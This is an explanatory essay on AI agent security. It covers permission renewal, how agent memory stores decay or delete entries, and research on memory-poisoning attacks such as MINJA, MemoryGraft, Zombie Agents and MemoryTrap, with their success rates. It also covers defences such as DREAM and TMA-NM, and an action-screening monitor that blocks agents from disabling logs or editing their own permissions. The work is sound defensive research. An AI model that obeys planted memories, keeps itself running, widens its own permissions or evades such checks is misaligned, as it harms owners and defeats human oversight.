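A program deciding whether to renew the office assistant's permissions could first check whether the task is still open. If the owner granted mailbox access to settle a dispute with a supplier and has since marked the dispute as closed, there is no reason to renew that access. The assistant must not be able to edit the record of the task's status, or a hijacked assistant could keep the task open forever. For ongoing work, such as sorting incoming mail, the owner has to confirm from time to time that they still want it done.

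Recent behaviour reveals more about whether an agent has been hijacked. Anthropic's auto mode blocks several actions that would also be good grounds for refusing a renewal, including switching off logs, changing the agent's own permission settings, searching for other credentials, and installing keys or scheduled jobs that would outlast the session. The renewal check should judge these actions without relying on the agent's explanation. The model that screens actions in auto mode is given the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, but not the agent's written reasoning or the tools' output. When Anthropic included that material, the model did worse at identifying actions the user had not authorised.

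The program can base renewal on which permissions the assistant has used. If the assistant read mail all week but sent none, the program could renew the permission to read and let the permission to send lapse. Use should count only if it traces back to something the owner asked for. Otherwise, an intruder could keep a permission from expiring by sending a pointless message every few days.

A check will also refuse some legitimate renewals. Anthropic's model wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 routine actions by the company's own staff. At that rate, an owner renewing 20 permissions every week would see about four mistaken refusals a year. That is bearable if a refusal leads to a question rather than a lost week of work. In auto mode, a blocked agent first looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to the user.

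A useful renewal request would name the task, list what the assistant has done with its access since the last renewal, and explain what will stop if the owner refuses. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about how to do the work rather than about safety, but they show that people will push back when they can see what they are agreeing to.

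The system also has to limit how often an agent can request renewal. NIST no longer accepts one method of approving logins on a phone, because attackers sent repeated requests until the annoyed user accepted one. A reviewer who refuses a hijacked agent nine times out of ten still has about a 65 percent chance of approving at least one of ten identical requests. A refusal should therefore stand until the owner reopens the matter.

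## How agent memories are made to fade, and what it costs

An owner usually notices when an agent's permission runs out, because the agent has to ask for it again, but the agent makes no such request when a memory fades. A formula in the memory store determines which entries the agent sees, and designers mostly choose that formula to keep answers accurate and searches fast. Fading might also remove an attacker's entries, but owners won't accept it as a defence if it makes the agent forget their suppliers.

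### From conversation to stored memory

After a conversation, a language model typically picks out the facts worth keeping and saves each one to the store as a short, dated note. The office assistant might save "the supplier's account number ends in 4471".

Many stores then merge the new entry with similar older ones. Until 2026 the widely used memory software Mem0 did this with a second call to the model, which compared each new fact with the existing entries and chose whether to add, update or delete an entry. Merging saves space but can change the meaning. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which claims in an agent's notes were sometimes worded more confidently than the user had worded them. Editing those notes made the agents rely on the claims less.

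The store converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a new task arrives, the store retrieves entries by comparing their embeddings with the task's and loading the closest few into the context window. An outdated account number is about as similar to "pay the supplier" as the current one, so similarity alone doesn't show which is current.

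Some systems eventually delete entries, while others only lower their rank.

### Two early formulas

*Generative Agents* (2023) described a simulated village in which each character had a running record of what it had seen and done. The program gave every memory a recency score based on h, the hours of game time since it last retrieved that memory:

recency = 0.995^h

A memory's recency score halved after about 138 hours without use, or just under six days. The program also scored each memory for relevance to the current situation and for importance, which the language model rated from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). It rescaled all three scores to between 0 and 1 and added them up. After a month without use, a memory's recency score was below 3 percent of its starting value, but this could lower its total by at most one point out of three, so an important, relevant memory could still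 rank first. The program did not delete any memories.

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, took their formula from Hermann Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century research on how people forget:

R = e^(−t/S)

Here R is retention and t is the time since the memory was stored or last recalled. S is the memory's strength, which starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to S and resets t to zero. If t is in days, a memory never recalled has a retention of e^(−3), or 5 percent, three days after storage. A memory recalled twice has a strength of 3, so three days after the second recall its retention is e^(−1), or 37 percent.

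Zhong and colleagues wanted a companion chatbot to seem more natural, and called their model "exploratory and highly simplified". The model would work badly for an office assistant. If a store deleted entries once retention fell to 5 percent, an entry would last about 3S days without use. A policy number needed once a year would last until its next use only if the assistant had already recalled it about 121 times.

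The formula is still in use. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) uses it with a deletion threshold, but its tests did not simulate the passage of time, so they provide no evidence about the effects of forgetting.

### Six ways to forget

These formulas cover decay with age and with disuse. Other methods act on different signals, and each can go wrong in its own way.

| Method | What sets it off | How it could fail the office assistant |
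|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | The entry reaches a set age | Deletes an account number that is still correct |
| Decay with age | Time since storage | Ranks a recent guess above an old, confirmed fact |
| Decay with disuse | Time since the last retrieval | Loses the details of a yearly insurance renewal |
| Eviction when full | The store reaches its size limit | Lets a burst of trivial notes push out useful ones |
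| Deletion of unhelpful entries | Poor results on tasks that used the entry | Blames a sound entry for an unrelated failure |
| Replacement | A newer entry contradicts it | Accepts a mistaken correction |

Later systems combine several of these and let some memories fade faster than others. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel, gives each memory an expiry date that depends on its importance. A character's general insights last between eight hours and eight days, and each retrieval extends that by the original lifespan.

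Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, divide memories into a long-term and a short-term layer. A memory's strength v falls as

v(t) = v(0) · e^(−λ·t^β)

where t is its age in days. The decay rate λ is lower for memories that are relevant, recent or often used. The exponent β is 0.8 in the long-term layer and 1.2 in the short-term one. At the base rate of 0.1, strength halves in 11.25 days in the long-term layer and 5.02 days in the short-term layer. After 30 days, a long-term memory still has 22 percent of its strength and a short-term one has 0.3 percent. The store deletes entries that become too weak or stay unused for too long.

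*AMV-L* (Bamidele, 2026) gives each memory entry a value that decays over time, rises when the agent retrieves the entry, and rises further if the entry goes into the model's prompt. High-value entries form a "hot" group that the system searches for every request. The system keeps the others in storage but mostly leaves them out of the search, and it may eventually delete those with the lowest values.

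Mem0 now offers decay as an option, off by default. According to Mem0's *Memory Decay*, it multiplies an entry's search score by about 1.5 just after use and by about 0.3 after many months without use. The entry stays in the store, and switching decay off restores the old ranking. The fivefold difference between the two factors can outweigh relevance, though Mem0 says the range is too narrow for that. A just-used entry that scores 0.20 would rise to 0.30, ahead of a long-idle entry that falls from 0.90 to 0.27. A search returns ten entries by default, so the idle entry could drop out of the results despite matching far better.

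### When deletion improves performance

An agent that learns from its past work can also repeat the mistakes in it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that stored completed tasks and used similar ones as examples for new tasks. One wrote code to answer questions about medical records, one planned routes for a self-driving car, and one identified attacks in network traffic. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern the paper calls "experience-following". If the stored output is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error, and the new output may then be stored as another example.

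The study compared agents that stored everything with agents that stored only results that passed a check. The strict check compared each result with the known correct answer, as a stand-in for a human reviewer. The loose check used a language model to judge each result. Some agents also deleted entries that they had rarely retrieved or that had led to poor results. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right.

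| What the agent kept | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that passed the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, minus rarely used entries | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, minus unhelpful entries | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Results that passed the loose check | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
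| The same, minus entries the model judged unhelpful | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that kept only their starting examples. Most of the improvement came from keeping bad results out of memory, and deletion under the strict check added one to four percentage points. Removing rarely used entries shrank the strictly checked stores by 60 to 83 percent with almost no loss of accuracy.

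An outdated fact can also mislead a model that has the current fact right beside it. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 74 questions about invented facts, each with four numbered statements. The researchers told the models that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced any older ones they contradicted. Given the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered every question correctly. When an outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5, a small model from 2024, and to 87.8 percent for the newer and larger Qwen3. Every error repeated the outdated fact.

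The outdated facts were often true in the real world, while the updates were made up. For a question about who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, the older statement named Pierre Beaumarchais, the real author, and the newer one named Thomas Kyd. Some of the errors may therefore reflect what the models learned in training rather than confusion about dates. A model would not have learned a supplier's old account number in training, so outdated facts might do less harm in an office.

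### When it hurts

In the network-attack test, deleting entries that a language model rated unhelpful cut accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 percent. Xiong and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's limited knowledge of the task, which sometimes led it to remove good examples. An office assistant would usually have to rely on the same kind of rating, because nobody compares each of its results with a known answer.

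The good results for deleting rarely used entries may not carry over to an office either. Each of Xiong and colleagues' agents did more than a thousand tasks of one kind, so a deleted example probably left similar ones behind. A supplier's account number has no similar entry that could replace it. If the assistant deletes the number, the owner has to provide it again, or the assistant may find a wrong one.

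The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) warns that memory stores that evict the least recently used entries may lose knowledge the agent seldom needs but can't make a correct decision without. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) likewise argues that rules based only on time discard old information that still matters. In its 300 simulated runs, a policy that combined timing, importance and summaries did best on a composite of coherence, goal completion, social recall, privacy and cost. That composite doesn't show how often an agent lost a rarely needed but essential fact.

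Wei and colleagues simulated 30 days of use and measured how many critical facts, such as a user's preferences and constraints, FadeMem and Mem0 retained. FadeMem retained 82.1 percent with 55 percent of the storage. Mem0 retained 78.4 percent with 100 percent of the storage, so some of the losses must have come from failures to find or use facts rather than from deletion. The two systems also answered questions about long conversations from the LoCoMo test. On questions that combine several facts, FadeMem scored 29.43 and Mem0 scored 28.37.

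It is hard to attribute that small lead to decay, because Wei and colleagues did not report a version of FadeMem with only decay switched off. They did switch off other parts, and the score fell to 13.63 without merging, 19.45 without the two layers and 22.88 without the handling of contradictions. A month is also too short to test whether FadeMem would keep a fact that the user needs once a year, and even in that month it lost more than one critical fact in six.

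### The case for keeping everything

In April 2026 Mem0 stopped its software from updating or deleting old memories when it writes new ones. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased key details and that deletion sometimes removed facts the user needed later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the new system keeps both locations, so it can infer that "your old neighborhood" is in New York. The office assistant might similarly need a supplier's old account number to check whether last year's payment went to the right place.

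Mem0's *Platform*, a migration guide, confirms that during this process "nothing is overwritten or deleted". Memories therefore accumulate, and search has to put the current ones first. Customers can still set expiry dates or delete entries themselves, so add-only storage does not rule out time limits.

Mem0's score on LoCoMo rose from 71.4 to 92.5. On LongMemEval, another test of memory across conversations, its score on questions about facts that had changed rose from 79.5 to 93.6. The second result matters more here because one might expect an add-only store to do worse on those questions. However, Mem0 also changed its search method and began storing facts stated by the agent as well as by the user, so the scores don't isolate the effect of keeping everything. On BEAM, which uses much longer histories, the new system scored 35.7 out of 100 for resolving contradictions at one million tokens,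 its lowest score in any category at that length.

The choice of test also favours keeping everything. tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Memory Needs a Garbage Collector* points out that LoCoMo and LongMemEval mostly reward remembering, so a store that never deletes anything can do well. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) proposes a score that also penalises the use of outdated facts:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

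P is the share of required current facts that the answer uses correctly, and F is the share of outdated facts that it avoids. The weight λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of facts checked. Suppose a question checks three current facts and one outdated one. An answer that gets all three right but also relies on the outdated one has P = 1, F = 0 and λ = 0.25, so it scores 0.75, while a test of recall alone would give it full marks.

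An agent that keeps everything can also slow down if every entry stays searchable. Bamidele compared AMV-L with a store that used only fixed lifetimes and kept every unexpired entry searchable. The share of requests that took more than two seconds was 13.8 percent with that store and 0.007 percent with AMV-L. Most of that gain came from searching fewer entries, which doesn't require deleting the rest. AMV-L was no better at finding useful memories than a simple rule that favoured recently used ones, so its more elaborate scoring mainly helped with speed.

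### Age and truth

Bamidele reports that most deployed agent systems manage memory by age, usually with a fixed lifetime. This is simple to run, but facts go out of date at very different rates. Suppose a supplier changes its account number once every ten years on average and its delivery estimate once every five days, with changes equally likely at any time. After 30 days, the stored account number has a 99 percent chance of being correct, and the delivery estimate has a 0.2 percent chance. A 30-day limit deletes both at that point, when the delivery estimate has already been wrong for about 25 days on average.

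If the owner wanted each entry to expire when its chance of being correct fell to 90 percent, the account number should last about 385 days and the delivery estimate about 13 hours. Setting lifetimes by importance, as GATSim does, would not achieve this, because both facts may be important even though the delivery estimate changes hundreds of times more often.

Some facts come with an end date. A one-time login code is useless after a few minutes, and a note that a supplier is closed until Monday can expire on Monday. Most other facts stop being true only when something happens, and the user may never tell the agent about it.

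*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such changes. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant should not suggest a bike route that week. Chao and colleagues built 400 similar scenarios, hid the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones, and asked three questions per scenario.

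The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2 percent of the questions correctly, and four of the five existing memory systems scored below 10 percent. Those systems all used GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, which scored 8.7 percent without a memory system. Gemini often identified a fact as outdated when asked about it directly but answered as if it were still true when the question assumed it. In the simpler scenarios, where the old and new statements concerned the same thing, its accuracy fell from 92 percent on direct questions to 30 percent on questions with a false assumption.

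The memory systems often found the new information but still answered incorrectly. LightMem, the best of the existing systems, retrieved it for 77.5 percent of the direct questions but got more than half of those wrong. When the new information first arrived, LightMem had the matching old entry among its top three results in 60.5 percent of cases, but classified only 3.3 percent of those entries as needing an update. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found a similar gap in agents that use tools. In 55 test episodes where one agent had retrieved the correct, current value, it acted on that value in only 30.

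When new information arrives, Chao and colleagues' prototype, CUPMem, searches for older entries that might be affected, including ones on related subjects, and marks each as current, outdated, replaced or uncertain. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score to 68 percent. On ordinary requests that mentioned neither fact, such as planning the week's commute, it scored only 32 percent in the simpler scenarios and 43 percent in the harder ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71 and 55 percent on the same requests without a memory system.

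Marking an entry as outdated has an advantage over deleting it, because the user may start cycling again once the broken leg heals. Poikarayil and colleagues also suggest retiring or labelling old facts while keeping a record of where they came from. A label only works if it controls what the model sees. In their test, the models sometimes used the older statement even though the numbering showed which one was older.

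### Forgetting on request

Good recall does not show that a memory store can mark or delete the right entry. In *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, Yang (2026) tested 13 configurations of memory software, including one Yang developed, on 385 difficult cases. In each case, Yang instructed the store to replace, release or permanently delete something, then checked whether the unwanted fact still appeared in the top ten search results. MemPalace, which keeps every word and has no way to delete, failed every case.

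Three stores that used fixed rules passed between 63 and 68 percent of cases, and had particular trouble when the same name or address appeared in different forms. Adding a language model to interpret each deletion raised the pass rate to about 92 percent in the two stores where Yang tried it. Each case then took about 2.3 seconds, up from less than a fifth of a second, but ordinary searches were no slower. The model also helped prevent excessive deletions, such as removing alice.smith's records when the request concerned only alice.

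Users' own requests to forget are harder to carry out. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 135 such requests into long conversations, including requests to forget a home address or everything medical. To pass, a system had to store the information first, remove it when asked, keep unrelated memories and still be able to learn similar facts later. It also had to withstand attempts to extract the information through role play, guessing and indirect questions. None of the six memory systems tested passed on more than 1.5 percent of the requests, and most passed on none.

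The systems either left the information recoverable with simple tricks or deleted far more than the user had asked. Deletion is hard partly because copies remain in raw conversations and summaries, and an expiry date on a single note would not remove those either.

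## Whether fading removes planted memories

A memory store that forgets old entries will eventually forget an attacker's entry too. The value of forgetting as a safety measure depends on how much harm the entry does first and how many genuine memories the owner loses. In one test that measured both, forgetting reduced the agent's ordinary accuracy more than it reduced the attacker's success.

### One entry, many sessions

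Memory poisoning is attractive to attackers because they have to succeed only once. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack called MINJA on agents whose users share one memory store. The attacker only sent the agent requests, as any user could. With a hospital agent, the attacker tried to make later questions about one patient return another patient's data. Across three agents, 98.2 percent of attempts put a malicious entry into the store, and 76.8 percent of later requests about the targeted subject produced the result the attacker wanted. On three of the four datasets, unrelated requests worked about as well as before, so other users would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

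An attacker can also plant memories through a document that the agent reads. In Srivastava and He's *MemoryGraft* (2025), a data-analysis agent read a file that left 10 malicious records in its memory alongside 100 genuine ones. The malicious records described unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks, as past successes. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, 23 of them (47.9 percent) malicious. The test measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show how often the agent would have taken the shortcuts. The records stay in the agent's memory until someone clears it.

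Companies as well as thieves have a motive to plant memories. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that some companies were planting recommendations in AI assistants' memories. An office's AI assistant with a planted recommendation might favour one supplier for months without its owner knowing why.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists memory poisoning as a risk for agents (ASI06) and advises letting unverified entries expire. An entry's lifetime then depends on whether anyone has checked it as well as on its age, and the experiments suggest that the check matters more.

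### Why age is a poor guide

Suppose the office assistant reads two emails on Monday morning and saves a fact from each. One is a false account number from a fake notice, and the other is a customer's new delivery address. A rule based only on age always gives the two facts the same score, so it deletes them at the same time. If the limit is short enough to remove the false number before the next invoice arrives, it removes the address by then too.

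Ranking by recency can help the attacker. Under MemoryBank's formula, a genuine account number that the assistant saved three days ago and hasn't used since has a retention of 5 percent, while a false number planted an hour ago has 96 percent. Dong and colleagues accept that decay usually weakens poisoning, because older entries lose influence, but note that a MINJA attacker can act at any time, including just before the victim's request.

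Many stores also strengthen an entry each time the agent recalls it, and attackers design their entries to be recalled. In the MemoryGraft test, the agent retrieved each malicious record 2.3 times on average and each genuine record 0.25 times. Srivastava and He did not test decay. Under MemoryBank's rule, however, a memory starts with a strength of 1 and gains 1 with each recall, so the average strength would be 3.3 for the malicious records and 1.25 for the genuine ones. If the store deleted entries once retention fell to 5 percent, an average malicious record would last about ten days after its last use, and an average genuine record would last less than four.

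The agent may also save the result of a poisoned task as an example to follow. *A-MemGuard*, which proposes checking related memories against one another, describes how such a result reinforces the original error and makes similar attacks easier. The new entry has a later date than the planted memory it came from, so it remains after that memory expires.

An attack can rely on this copying. In *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the planted text makes the agent repeatedly write it back into memory. Some agents in the study kept only their most recent text. They lost ordinary planted text once newer material pushed it out, but the self-renewing text remained in every later round of a test lasting about 20 rounds. A seven-day limit would have the same weakness, because an entry that the agent rewrites every day, without anyone reviewing it, is never more than a day old.

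In a searchable store of 3,000 entries, the same attack built up about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary attacks, so deleting one copy would achieve little. Having the agent save its own reflections or refined lessons instead of the raw history worked much better, cutting attack success from about 77 percent to 15 percent or less. Yang and colleagues don't consider this a sufficient defence, since the agent can still turn a malicious action into a general rule and save that.

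In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted one entry in a memory system, then ran ordinary conversations while the system forgot older material. Between the 10th and 40th rounds, attack success fell from 95 to 90 percent, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 94 to 86 percent. They attribute this to an attacker's ability to make an entry look important, which makes the system more likely to keep it. The entry might have faded in a test longer than 40 rounds, but by then the owner would have lost more genuine memories too.

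The same study suggests that screening entries before saving them works better than forgetting them later. In Hermes, an open-source agent, the model helps decide what to save. The attack succeeded 96 percent of the time with GPT-4o, 71 percent with GPT-5.4 and 12 percent with Claude Opus 4.6. In another test, a separate memory system saved the entries and Claude Opus 4.6 only wrote the answers, and the attack succeeded 88 percent of the time. The two tests differed in other ways, but the 76-point gap between the Claude results is far larger than the five-point improvement from forgetting.

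### When an empty memory helps the attacker

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a reason to be cautious about wiping an assistant's memory every month, as an owner who distrusts that memory might do. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, they repeated the MINJA attack on an agent that answers questions about health records. They used 50 variants of the malicious message to try to make the agent return one patient's length of stay when asked about another's. For each new question, the agent retrieved the past requests with the most similar spelling and used them as examples.

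| Memory before the attack | Past requests retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.9% |
| Six genuine entries | 3 | 6.7% | 0% |
| Six genuine entries | 5 | 20% | 13.3% |
| Six genuine entries | 10 | 38% | 27.3% |

Four of the six genuine entries were general health questions, and two concerned the targeted patient. Those two resembled the new question more closely than the malicious entries did, because the malicious ones also mentioned a second patient. With GPT-4o-mini, they usually kept the malicious entries out of the context window. Llama still took in the malicious instruction nearly every time, but it followed the pattern of the genuine examples. Retrieving more entries brought the malicious ones back. (The agents in the last two rows received four malicious messages instead of two, but that change had no significant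 effect on its own.)

A short time limit on everything could therefore remove some of the agent's protection. A planted entry that lasts a year in a store with relevant genuine entries, and works 6.7 percent of the time, does as much harm as one that works every time for 24 days. If a 30-day limit has left the store with no relevant entries, a new planted entry works 62 percent of the time and does as much harm as one that works every time for 19 days. Cutting the lifetime to a twelfth would reduce the harm per attack by only about a quarter. This is a pessimistic case, since a busy assistant would soon collect new genuine entries.

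The study covers only one pair of patients, one question and six starting entries, and both models date from 2024. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a real hospital system with millions of records, but other evidence is less reassuring. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of genuine requests from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9 to 31.1 percent on one hospital database. On another, it fell only from 95.6 to 88.9 percent, and with a shopping agent it hardly changed. In the MemPoison tests, a single planted entry among 7,000 genuine ones was still the top search result for more than 95 percent of the requests it targeted. Genuine memories protect an agent only when they match the request better than the planted one does.

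Sunil and colleagues also built a defence that includes decay. A model and a set of fixed checks give each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1, and the store accepts only memories with high scores. An entry's score then declines with age, and the agent ignores entries whose scores have fallen below a threshold. The researchers expected this to make the memory "self-healing", as old malicious entries lost their influence. They sent 101 malicious requests to agents running on two models.

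With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate memories, including the harmless ones. This kept out every malicious entry but left the agent with no memory, so there were no entries for decay to act on.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence accepted 82 of 151 candidate entries, including 54 malicious ones, and gave all 82 a trust score of exactly 1. A simulated retrieval filter with a threshold of 0.5 removed none of them. Waiting longer would not have helped much, because entries with the same starting trust and decay rate reach the threshold at the same age. The filter would drop the 28 harmless entries along with the 54 malicious ones. The scoring even had an advantage it would lack in practice, because one of its checks compared the agent's answers with known correct ones.

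### Faster decay for suspicious entries

A decay scheme could work better if malicious entries faded faster than genuine ones. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes DREAM, a system that tries to do this. Each memory has a weight between 0 and 1. To rank search results, the store multiplies this weight by the memory's similarity to the current task. An entry with a weight near 0 stays in the store but rarely reaches the model.

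Between tasks, DREAM adds a little random noise to each memory's embedding. It then measures how well the memory holds its position, on the theory that planted entries are less stable than genuine ones. A memory that scores more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average counts as suspicious in that round. Its suspicion score s, which runs from 0 to 1, goes up, and its weight shrinks:

λ = λ₀ · (1 + k·s) · (1 − c)

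new w = w · e^(−λ)

Here λ₀ is the basic decay rate, k sets how much suspicion speeds up decay, and c, also from 0 to 1, measures how useful the memory has been in past tasks. In the hospital tests, λ₀ was 0.4 and k was 10. A memory with no record of usefulness and a suspicion score of 0 has a decay rate of 0.4 and loses a third of its weight each round. If its suspicion score is 1, the rate is 4.4 and it loses 99 percent. Memories that are both stable and useful recover 60 percent of their missing weight each round.

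Liu and colleagues tested DREAM against MINJA on two sets of hospital records, eICU and MIMIC-III, and on StrategyQA, a set of general questions that need several steps of reasoning.

| Task and model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DREAM | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, GPT-5.4-mini | 90.7% | 1.6% | 69.5% | 77.0% |
| eICU, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5% | 0% | 54.2% | 62.5% |
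| MIMIC-III, GPT-5.4-mini | 63.4% | 0% | 44.2% | 49.1% |
| MIMIC-III, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.7% | 0% | 44.2% | 48.5% |
| StrategyQA, GPT-5.4-mini | 90.8% | 12.0% | 28.5% | 58.4% |
| StrategyQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 2.8% | 21.6% | 62.4% |

These are the best results for any fading scheme against planted memories, and accuracy also rose. But decay depends on the number of repair rounds, which the owner can run at any time, rather than on a memory's age, and the protection comes from the noise test. In experiments with AgentPoison, an attack that puts malicious entries directly into the store, attack success on eICU was 2.1 percent with DREAM and 99.5 percent with the noise switched off. Setting k to 0, so that suspicion no longer sped up decay, left attack success at 2.1 percent, as expected, since ten rounds at the basic rate already reduce a weight to 2 percent of its starting value.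 However, accuracy fell from 85.0 to 65.8 percent.

The defense is sensitive to its settings. In the same experiments, attack success stayed at about 2 percent or below with basic decay rates of 0.6 and 0.9, but rose to 99 percent with rates of 0.7 and 0.8. Liu and colleagues don't explain this. An owner who chose 0.7 or 0.8 would see no sign of the problem until an attack succeeded.

DREAM was also less reliable on general questions. On StrategyQA with GPT-5.4-mini, 12 percent of MINJA attacks still worked against DREAM. Asking a model to screen the retrieved memories stopped all of them, with accuracy only six points lower. With a different search method, DREAM cut AgentPoison's final success rate to 2 percent on the same task, but it was less accurate, at 36.5 percent, than all four rival defences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the noise test worked could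 try to design entries that pass it, but they consider this unlikely because the attacker would need more knowledge than most studies of memory poisoning assume.

Genuine memories could fade too. The threshold for suspicion is relative to the average, so some entries will usually fall below it even if nobody has attacked the store. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 21 percent will fall below it each round. An entry also needs a usefulness score above 0.5 to regain weight, and the entries retrieved for a task share the credit for its success. If four entries always share it equally, their scores will settle at 0.25 or less. A policy number that the office assistant needs once a year would have little chance to earn credit. With a usefulness score of zero, it would drop below DREAM's archive threshold of 0.1 after six rounds. The accuracy figures all come from agents under attack, so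 they don't show how much a clean store would lose.

The comparison of time and token use has a similar gap. Answering ten questions took 178 seconds and about 46,000 tokens with DREAM, compared with 214 to 433 seconds and 57,000 to 75,000 tokens with the other defences. Liu and colleagues give no figures for an agent without a defence, so the time and tokens that DREAM adds are unknown.

### Judging an entry by its origin

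Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that a memory's power to cause an action should depend on where the memory came from. In Louck's system, TMA-NM, a program outside the model labels each memory with its origin when the agent saves it. The label depends on the channel the information arrived through, such as the user's prompt, a trusted tool or a web page, and the memory's text cannot change it.

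A memory from the user or a trusted tool can support an action such as a payment, and the agent's own notes can inform its answers. A memory from an untrusted source can't cause an important action by itself, no matter how old it is or how convincing it looks. If the office assistant learned a supplier's new account number from an email, it could pay that account only after two independent trusted sources confirmed the number or the owner approved that exact payment, however many emails repeated the number. The two sources might be the firm's supplier register and the bank.

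Louck tested eight models in simulated tasks. Without a defence, direct attacks succeeded 84 percent of the time, and attacks that disguised where the information came from succeeded 68 percent. A defence that judged memories by their content stopped all the direct attacks but none of the disguised ones. A defence that tracked which memories came from which others also stopped the direct attacks but let through 47 percent of the disguised ones. TMA-NM stopped both kinds and allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. It also stopped all 1,152 attempts based on four published attacks, including MemoryGraft. Its check takes about a millionth of a second because it doesn't call a model.

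Louck also varied the number of sessions between planting a memory and using it, from none to eight. Attacks on undefended agents succeeded between 51 and 61 percent of the time across that range. Attack success against TMA-NM stayed at zero, since a label doesn't weaken with time. An attacker therefore gains nothing by waiting, and the owner doesn't need to rely on the planted entry fading.

Louck used a computer-checked model to prove that this kind of rule is sufficient for a small system with three memory slots and up to two sessions. Part of the argument also extends to larger systems. The proof assumes that the labels are correct. TMA-NM can fail if an attacker controls two independent trusted sources, and 67 percent of attacks succeeded in a test of that case. The MINJA attacker is an ordinary user, so a system with shared memory has to treat one user's messages as untrusted when it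 acts for another. Even that would fail if an attacker hijacked a user's account.

When there aren't two trusted sources, the rule also relies on the owner, who has to approve the action. People often approve dangerous requests, as Anthropic's test of permission prompts showed. The owner would at least be judging one specific payment, which is easier than judging a general request for access.

### How a summary can hide an entry's source and age

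One of the disguises in Louck's tests requires no skill from the attacker, because the agent creates it. The agent reads a web page containing a malicious instruction and saves a note about it in its own words. The note looks like one of the agent's own memories, and if the system has lost the link to the web page, a later check has no basis for rejecting it. TMA-NM prevents this by giving every note the label of its least trusted source.

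Summaries could defeat a time limit in the same way, although Louck did not test this. Each memory in TMA-NM records when the agent wrote it, and an expiry rule would naturally count from that date. Suppose unverified entries expire after seven days, and the assistant summarizes its notes every sixth day. If a false account number is saved on day 0, that entry expires on day 7, but the summary written on day 6 repeats the number and lasts until day 13. The next summary, written on day 12, repeats it again and lasts until day 19. The number therefore stays in memory indefinitely, even though each entry expires on time.

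The remedy is to make a summary expire no later than the earliest expiry date among its sources, much as a helper's delegated permissions can't outlast its parent's. The drawback is that a summary of 50 notes would disappear as soon as the first of them expired. The system could avoid that by keeping a separate date for each fact, or by rewriting the summary without the expired note, provided it has kept the original notes. Labels of origin have a similar drawback. If a month's summary draws on even one outside email, TMA-NM treats the whole summary as untrusted.

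Expiry would still be useful alongside such labels, because TMA-NM controls actions but does not stop an untrusted memory from influencing what the agent says. The planted recommendations that Microsoft reported could work this way, by changing an assistant's advice while its owner makes the purchase. A short lifetime for unverified entries would limit this influence if summaries kept the entries' original dates. The benefit would depend on how often the company could plant the recommendation again. With a seven-day limit, a recommendation planted once a month would be active about 23 percent of the time, while one planted every week would always be active.

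## Standing instructions, and the danger of forgetting restrictions

A planted instruction can affect every task, while a planted supplier account number does harm only when the assistant pays that supplier. An owner would therefore want a planted instruction to expire quickly. But the owner's own rules are also standing instructions, and agents often lose them by accident.

### An instruction that outlasted its project

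In the Claude Code case that OWASP recounts, which Cisco named MemoryTrap, malicious content moved from a copied software project into the agent's lasting configuration. Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude Code obeyed it on every prompt. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to store a secret key. The agent recommended writing the key directly into the project's source code and gave no warning.

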